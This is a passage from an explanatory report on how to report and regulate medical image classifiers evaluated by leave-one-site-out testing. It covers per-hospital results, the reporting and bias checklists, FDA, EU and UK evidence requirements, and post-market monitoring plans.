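Collins and colleagues object to the word "validated" because it suggests that a model has reached some set standard, and readers may even take it as approval for clinical use. Debray and colleagues add that it implies a yes-or-no answer, when the purpose of a validation study is to measure how well a model performs. "Across three hospitals" suggests that the final model was tested three times, when nobody has tested it. The 77% is an average, so it doesn't show the failure at hospital 3. Accuracy also depends heavily on prevalence. Where 2% of patients have the disease, a program that called everyone healthy would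 be 98% accurate.

An accurate summary is longer, but still fits in a paragraph:

> The developers tested the classifier on 200 patients from each of three hospitals, each time training it on data from the other two. At a threshold set beforehand, it found 90 of 100 diseased patients at hospital 1 and 84 at hospital 2, but only 36 at hospital 3, which used a scanner model missing from the training data. It wrongly flagged 12, 24 and 14 of 100 healthy patients at hospitals 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The final version was trained on data from all three hospitals, and nobody has tested it on new patients. Three hospitals are too few to predict how well it will work at a fourth. Half of the test patients had the disease, and where it is rarer, a smaller share of positive results will be correct. Hospitals should test the classifier on their own patients before relying on it, especially if they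 use a different scanner.

### A hospital where the classifier failed

A failure should appear with its original score in both the main table and the summary. The description should separate what happened from what might explain it. For hospital 3, it could read: "The classifier missed 64 of 100 diseased patients. The scanner was new to it, but these were also the only emergency patients, so the test cannot show which difference was responsible."

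Developers should not describe a failure using the most flattering measure. In the pancreatic-cyst study, for example, the network had high accuracy at Northwestern even though it missed most of the high-risk patients there.

If the developers then change the classifier, they should report the results before and after the change, and say that they used hospital 3's results to make it. The TRIPOD-Cluster checklist, which Debray and colleagues published in 2023 for prediction models that use data from several hospitals or studies, covers this situation. Authors who follow it report any differences between hospitals that led them to drop a hospital or a predictor, and report an updated model's performance at each hospital as well as overall.

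### A hospital too small to judge

Suppose a fourth hospital had supplied 14 patients, three of them diseased, and the classifier had found two of the three. Reporting a sensitivity of 67% would suggest far more precision than the data support, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 94%. It is more accurate to say that the classifier found two of three diseased patients, which is too few to judge its sensitivity. The hospital should stay in the table, because omitting it could make readers suspect that an inconvenient result had been hidden.

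The same caution applies to good results. Allegheny has the highest AUC in the plot, but it has only four high-risk patients and its interval runs from 0.56 to 0.97, so calling it the hospital where the network works best would be wrong.

There is no sharp boundary between small and adequate samples. Debray and colleagues mention a recommendation of at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, and warn that even larger samples can give imprecise estimates. None of the pancreatic-cyst centres had 100 high-risk patients. In a review of covid-19 prediction models that Debray and colleagues cite, 79% of validation studies also had fewer than 100 patients with the outcome. Treating all such hospitals as uninformative would discard most of the available evidence, so authors should show these hospitals' results with intervals and keep "too few to judge" for hospitals below a minimum set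 in advance.

When every hospital is too small to analyse separately, Debray and colleagues advise authors to say so and use the ordinary TRIPOD checklist instead.

### What the guidelines cover

Several published guidelines are relevant to these reports. Kachmar and colleagues distinguish reporting guidelines, which cover whether a paper contains enough information, from risk-of-bias tools, which cover whether the study's design could have distorted the result. A paper can do well on either one and poorly on the other.

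The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaced the 2015 TRIPOD checklist and covers models built with either regression or machine learning. STARD-AI, published in 2025, is for studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses a condition. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* (2026), a systematic review, still included the 2024 version of CLAIM, the imaging checklist mentioned earlier. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions for assessing the risk of bias in how developers built and tested a prediction model.

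| Guideline | What it covers that bears on differences between hospitals |
|---|---|
| TRIPOD-Cluster | patients, dates and number of outcomes at each source; performance with intervals, overall and at each hospital; how the authors measured variation between hospitals, and what they found |
| TRIPOD+AI | number and location of centres; patients at each source; how the authors chose thresholds; variation between hospitals, if they examined it |
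| STARD-AI | where the data came from and how the authors divided them; model version; how scores became diagnoses |
| CLAIM, 2024 update | data sources; imaging protocol; who supplied the reference standard; the level at which training and test data are separate; intended sample size |
| PROBAST+AI | whether the patients are representative; whether preprocessing and diagnosis were similar for everyone; leakage; sample size; calibration |

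The STARD-AI entry follows Kachmar and colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (2026) adds that the guideline emphasises annotation, preprocessing and external evaluation. The CLAIM items come from *Performance of Commercial Deep Learning-Based Radiation Dose Optimization Software in Pediatric Radiology*, a review that applies the updated checklist.

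TRIPOD-Cluster fits a leave-one-site-out test best because it is the only one of these guidelines that explicitly calls for performance at each hospital. Under the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, authors report variation between hospitals "if examined", so a team that never examined this variation could follow the checklist and publish only an average, though the statement refers authors to TRIPOD-Cluster if their analysis accounts for several hospitals. Neither checklist mentions a prediction interval, so authors have to decide to include one themselves.

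CLAIM leaves a similar gap. A team could satisfy the checklist item by correctly reporting that it separated training and test data by patient, even though every hospital contributed to both. Readers therefore need to check the level at which the authors say they separated the data.

Several PROBAST+AI questions are relevant to hospitals and clustering, though none mentions either explicitly. One is whether researchers who used resampling repeated every development step each time. In a leave-one-site-out test, this means tuning the model again for each withheld hospital. Moons and colleagues also distinguish bias, which is systematic error, from imprecision, which comes from a small test sample. A careful test at three hospitals could therefore have a low risk of bias but provide little evidence about performance at a fourth.

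Assessors can also lower the overall rating of a study without external validation from high to low risk of bias if it used a large dataset, included internal validation and raised no other concerns. For a claim about new hospitals, they should judge "large" by the number of hospitals as well as patients. Under PROBAST+AI, assessors separately judge applicability, meaning whether the patients, images and diagnoses match their intended use. This is closest to the clinician's question, which only someone who knows the local hospital can answer.

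Kachmar and colleagues also advise reviewers to check separately for leakage and for confidence intervals that ignore which images come from the same patient, because keeping patients separate between training and test data prevents only leakage. Similarly, holding out whole hospitals does not correct a confidence interval that treats patients from the same hospital as independent.

Reviewers of diagnostic accuracy studies often use a different risk-of-bias tool, QUADAS, whose third version came out in 2026. Kachmar and colleagues explain that it applies to a particular accuracy estimate rather than a whole study. Reviewers of a leave-one-site-out test would therefore have to say whether they are judging the average across hospitals or the result from one.

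### How well do authors follow them?

Compliance is uneven, and often worst for the items that matter most here. Christodoulou and colleagues examined all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 MICCAI meeting. They found that 54.8% reported no measure of how much performance varied, and only one paper gave a confidence interval. Of the papers that gave a standard deviation, 61.7% did not explain how it was calculated. These papers are about outlining structures rather than classifying patients, but they come from the same research community.

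*AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours*, a review of 325 studies, found that titles and abstracts followed 98% of the relevant CLAIM checklist items on average, but methods sections scored only 19.8 out of 38. Scores rose over the years.

A study can comply with most items on the CLAIM checklist and still have serious omissions. In *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* (2026), a review of classifiers for inflammation around dental implants, the studies complied with 73.3% of CLAIM items on average. None had external validation, none described the patients in the training and test sets separately, and few gave any measure of uncertainty. A clinician would learn more from those three facts than from the average. CLAIM's developers did not intend it as a score, and Kachmar and colleagues recommend looking at individual items. They also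 note that authors often say they followed CLAIM without supplying a completed checklist.

Clinicians can misunderstand even a complete report, so before publication developers can show the summary to a few clinicians who had no part in the work. They could ask each clinician how many of 1,000 local patients the classifier would flag, how many of the flagged patients would have the disease, and whether the test covered their scanner. If the clinicians cannot answer, or answer with the average accuracy, the summary needs rewriting.

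## What evidence do regulators ask for?

A regulator decides whether a company may sell a particular version of a classifier for a stated use. Leave-one-site-out results are only indirect evidence for this decision, because they evaluate a training procedure through temporary models that no hospital will use. The rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom mostly concern tests of the finished device, so any account of how much weight regulators would give these results is partly inference.

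### The American guidance and its status

In the United States, a company that sells software for marking suspicious areas on radiology images usually makes a 510(k) submission. In it, the company shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale, called the predicate. Four FDA guidance documents are relevant to image classifiers:

| Guidance | Status | What it covers |
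|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled device software | draft, January 2025 | any medical device with an AI component |
| Computer-assisted detection: 510(k) submissions | final, September 2022 | software that marks possible abnormalities for a clinician |
| Computer-assisted detection: clinical performance | final, September 2022 | tests of how clinicians perform with such software |
| Predetermined change control plans | final, August 2025 | changes that a company plans to make to an AI device after authorisation |

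The first was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). A year earlier, the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the second-priority list.

The two final documents on detection leave out many of the classifiers discussed so far. FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) covers software that points to a lung nodule, for example, but not software that also gives the probability that the nodule is malignant. It also excludes software that decides which scans a clinician need not read. The draft would cover all of these.

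Even final FDA guidance contains only recommendations, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. Regulations are binding, and FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) cites one that covers "medical image analyzers", which include software that looks for breast cancer on mammograms and tooth decay on X-rays. The regulation requires the test data to contain enough cases from important subgroups, including those defined by how the images were acquired, to give a performance estimate and confidence interval for each.

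### Test sites

The draft and the 2022 guidance on 510(k) submissions differ most on where test data should come from:

| | Draft on AI-enabled devices | Final guidance on detection software |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | test data generally come from sites not used in development, and developers cannot see them | test data are independent of the development data, and developers cannot see them |
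| Number of sites | one is generally not enough; three or more geographically diverse US sites may be | no minimum; suggests taking consecutive eligible cases from each site |
| Scanners | results for different equipment | evidence for the range of equipment named in the labelling |
| Subgroups | patient characteristics, disease severity, site and equipment | enough cases to estimate performance in each important subgroup |
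| Confidence intervals | for all performance estimates | for all performance measures |

A company could follow the 2022 recommendation on independence by testing on new patients from the hospitals that supplied its development data, but under the draft it would generally need data from other hospitals. The FDA also suggests including different kinds of practice, such as a large academic hospital and a community hospital.

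Three sites is an example of what may be appropriate, and testing at three does not guarantee authorisation. Three sites are also a weak basis for predicting performance elsewhere, since the classifier would still have about a one-in-four chance of performing worse at a fourth hospital than at any of the first three.

In the draft, the FDA recommends that companies using foreign data compare the foreign patients and medical practice with those in the United States. It also says that AI devices may need a higher proportion of American test data than other devices. A classifier developed and tested only at the five Korean hospitals in the stomach-tissue study would therefore probably also need testing at American sites.

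Any link between the disease and the equipment in the training data must also be absent at the new sites. The FDA warns that a shortcut is particularly hard to detect if the test data contain the same link.

### Scanners and subgroups

Testing detection software on patients with every scanner model would be expensive, and the FDA accepts several kinds of evidence that the software works across scanners. A company can compare results by scanner make and model, use simulated images if it has shown the simulation is valid, or give a sound technical argument that scanners with similar underlying technology are compatible. It should then list the compatible devices or technologies in the product labelling.

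The technical argument could easily be wrong, although it appeals to small companies. In the Spanish chest X-ray experiment, the classifier did worse at a second hospital that had the same model of X-ray machine. A sound argument about the scanner would not have ruled out problems with the patients or the hospital's procedures.

The FDA expects a subgroup to be large enough for a statistically significant result only if the company makes a specific claim about that subgroup. For example, a company might show that a classifier performs acceptably across all its test patients and give only a wide confidence interval for patients scanned on a less common machine. To advertise better performance on that machine, the company would need enough patients scanned on it to test that claim.

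### What the confidence interval covers

FDA guidance only recommends that companies report confidence intervals for AI devices, although André and colleagues state that the FDA requires it. For medical image analysers, however, the regulation does require confidence intervals for subgroups.

The draft also explains that companies can decide whether a device has passed by setting a performance goal in advance, such as a sensitivity of 80%, and comparing it with the lower limit of the 95% interval. An observed sensitivity of 85% is therefore not enough if the interval extends down to 75%.

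A classifier can pass such a test overall and still do badly at one hospital. Suppose three hospitals each supply 46 diseased patients:

| Test hospital | Diseased patients found | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 45 of 46 | 98% | 89% to 100% |
| G | 44 of 46 | 96% | 85% to 99% |
| H | 35 of 46 | 76% | 62% to 86% |
| All three | 124 of 138 | 90% | 84% to 94% |

The combined result exceeds the goal of 80%, but the classifier misses almost a quarter of the diseased patients at hospital H. A difference this large would rarely occur by chance if the classifier worked equally well at every site. The FDA expects companies to justify pooling data from several sites both statistically and clinically, which would be difficult here without explaining the worse result at hospital H.

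In the draft, the FDA warns that ignoring the correlation between several observations of one patient can make intervals too narrow. The combined interval here similarly ignores the correlation between patients from the same hospital. A company can reasonably use this interval for its main test, as long as it describes the result as performance at these three hospitals and reports each hospital's result separately.

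### Clinicians using the device

For imaging software that helps clinicians make decisions, the main evidence in a submission is typically a reader study. Clinicians interpret the same images with and without the software, and researchers compare their performance. The FDA cites an international principle that developers should focus on the performance of the "Human-AI Team". A classifier with a high AUC may add little if clinicians already find the same cases.

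The FDA notes that clinicians who all come from the same clinic may not represent the people who will use the device. Companies therefore have to consider variety among the clinicians who read the images, as well as among hospitals and patients. They often include extra diseased cases because a study with the usual proportion would have to be very large. But the clinicians may notice how common disease is in the study and interpret the images differently.

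A leave-one-site-out test measures none of this, even if it covers many hospitals. It could help a company decide whether a classifier is good enough to justify a reader study, which is usually much more expensive.

### Could leave-one-site-out results be the main evidence?

Under the FDA's recommendations, probably not. This is an inference, but there are several reasons for it.

None of the development hospitals is a new test site for the final model, and the leave-one-site-out scores come from other versions of the software. In its draft guidance, the FDA asks companies to describe any differences between the version they tested and the version they will release, and to assess how those differences could affect safety and effectiveness.

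The final model is trained on data from one more hospital than each temporary model, and retraining can change every number in a network. The FDA lists a change to the training data among its examples of changes that may significantly affect detection software. This caution is reasonable, since the Canadian mammography classifier got worse when its developers added outside exams.

Developers have also often seen the leave-one-site-out results many times while improving a classifier. The FDA discourages repeated use of test data because software can become tuned to the cases. If a company wants to reuse some, the FDA recommends strict controls:

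- draw the test cases at random from a larger database that keeps growing
- set a small, fixed limit on how often each case can be used
- keep individual results away from the developers
- log every use of the data
- report results separately for reused and new cases

Few leave-one-site-out tests could meet these conditions, since the same data serve for training in the other rounds.

Leave-one-site-out results can still serve as supporting evidence in a submission. The draft recommends describing how the company trained and tuned the model, including the results of any "tuning evaluation". The leave-one-site-out scores could go in that description, clearly labelled as results from temporary models. They would show the FDA how much performance varied between the development hospitals and whether the outside test sites were unusually easy.

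A company could also sell one of the temporary models. With five hospitals, it might commit in advance to the model trained on hospitals A to D, and hospital E would then be an external test site for that model. But the FDA generally considers one site too few. If the company instead chose among the five models after seeing their scores, it would be using the test data to select a model. It could develop the classifier on two hospitals and test it on the other three, but the training data would be much less varied. It is usually better to find three outside hospitals that can supply test images.

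### Changes after authorisation

The results could be more useful when a company plans to retrain its classifier after authorisation. The law firm Knobbe Martens describes a predetermined change control plan as a document that sets out which changes a company will make to an AI device and how it will assess them. The final guidance for AI devices dates from December 2024, according to an FDA list. The current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

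If a company plans to retrain its classifier each time it obtains images from a new scanner model, the regulator has to judge the procedure for producing future classifiers. A leave-one-site-out test evaluates such a procedure. The company could withhold the images from each existing scanner model in turn, then add them back and retrain, to show how retraining affects performance on both the added scanner model and the others. It would still need to test each retrained version on separate data before release. This use of the method is an inference, and the FDA might not accept it for a particular device.

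### The European Union

An image classifier sold for diagnosis in the European Union is a medical device under the Medical Device Regulation (EU) 2017/745. Software that provides information for diagnostic decisions generally falls into class IIa or higher. For these classes, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to assess devices.

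Under Article 61, the manufacturer must specify and justify how much clinical evidence the device needs, given its characteristics and intended purpose. The Regulation sets no minimum number of hospitals. That gives a small company freedom to argue for its own study design, but makes it harder to predict what a notified body will accept. The manufacturer must also keep the clinical evaluation up to date after the device goes on sale.

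The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. Under Article 10, the training, validation and testing data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. They must also reflect, as far as that purpose requires, the geographical setting where people will use the system. "Validation data" here means data used for tuning, as in machine learning. Under Article 15, the system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and in the instructions for use the provider must state the accuracy and how it was measured.

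As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for AI in products such as medical devices until August 2028 at the latest. Companies should check the current text of the Act before planning around either date.

Leave-one-site-out results would probably be supporting evidence in the EU too. The AI Act defines testing data as data used to evaluate the AI system independently before it goes on the market, and the temporary models trained for each held-out site are not that system. The results could still help a manufacturer show that its data represent different hospitals. Neither the AI Act nor the Medical Device Regulation addresses the method directly, so a notified body would have to judge its value in each case.

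### The United Kingdom and the international principles

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in Great Britain under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 and also accepts many devices that carry the European CE mark. Stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in June 2025. These regulations do not specify how many hospitals an AI device must be tested in, and they concern the product a company sells. Leave-one-site-out results are therefore likely to serve only as supporting evidence, as in the European Union.

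In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA jointly published ten non-binding principles of Good Machine Learning Practice. Under one of them, training and test data should be independent, and developers should consider patients, image acquisition and sites as possible sources of dependence. Leave-one-site-out testing follows this principle within each round, but not for the final model. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published its own version of the principles in 2025.

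### What authorised devices disclose

Public information about past authorisations often doesn't show how many hospitals a company used. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices authorised from 2015 to 2020.

| What the public summaries reported | Devices |
|---|---|
| Number of test sites not given | 89 |
| One site | 4 |
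| Two sites | 8 |
| Three or more sites | 29 |

Only 29 of the 130 devices (22%) had a publicly reported test at three or more sites. The summaries for 59 devices did not give the number of patients or images tested, and the median among the other 71 was 300. If 300 patients were split evenly across three hospitals and 20% had the disease, each hospital would have supplied 20 patients with the disease.

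These figures describe what companies and the FDA made public, and the full submissions may have contained more. They also predate all four current guidance documents. Abulibdeh and colleagues found more recently that few authorised devices have links to registered prospective trials, but this gives little information about the number of hospitals.

The FDA's draft could improve disclosure because it includes an example public summary with a "model card", a short description of a device's intended use, performance and limitations. But model cards would remain voluntary, so a hospital may still have to ask the manufacturer for results by site.

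### A small developer's submission

Suppose a small company has developed a classifier on data from five hospitals and has arranged to test it at three others in the United States. It should write the test protocol before anyone sees the results. The protocol would name the software version and threshold, the eligible patients, the reference standard, the main performance goals and the subgroups. It would also explain how the company chose the sample size and how it will count images the software rejects. The FDA recommends that companies ask it to review such protocols before the study begins, which could save this one from paying for a test the agency considers inadequate.

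The main results would be the finished classifier's performance at the three outside hospitals, combined and for each hospital, with confidence intervals. The submission would also give the number of diseased and healthy patients at each hospital, the scanner models and any departures from the protocol. The leave-one-site-out results for the five development hospitals would go in the description of how the company built the classifier. If the device is an aid for clinicians, the company would probably need a reader study too.

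The intended use should match this evidence. If the three hospitals used only two scanner models, the company should limit the labelling to those models or provide evidence for others. If the classifier failed at one hospital, the company should do more than add a warning, because the FDA cautions that telling users about a significant risk may not be enough to control it. If the company knows which scanner or patients caused the failure, it might exclude them from the intended use. If it instead changes the classifier, it needs new test data.

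The monitoring plan would state what the company will measure after release, how often, and who will respond to a problem. One measure is the proportion of images that the classifier flags on each scanner, which is simple to track because it requires no diagnoses. Suppose a hospital normally has 500 images a month and the classifier flags 12% of them, or 60. If the images are independent, the monthly count would rarely fall outside 38 to 82 by chance. A count of 110 after a software update would be a reason to stop relying on the classifier until someone has compared the old and new images.

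The number of positive results can stay stable while missed cases and false alarms both rise, so the plan should include regular checks against confirmed diagnoses, with enough cases to detect a serious fall in sensitivity. The company should also state in the plan what would lead it to withdraw the classifier from a hospital, and whether it could retrain the classifier under an authorised change control plan or would need to make a new submission.
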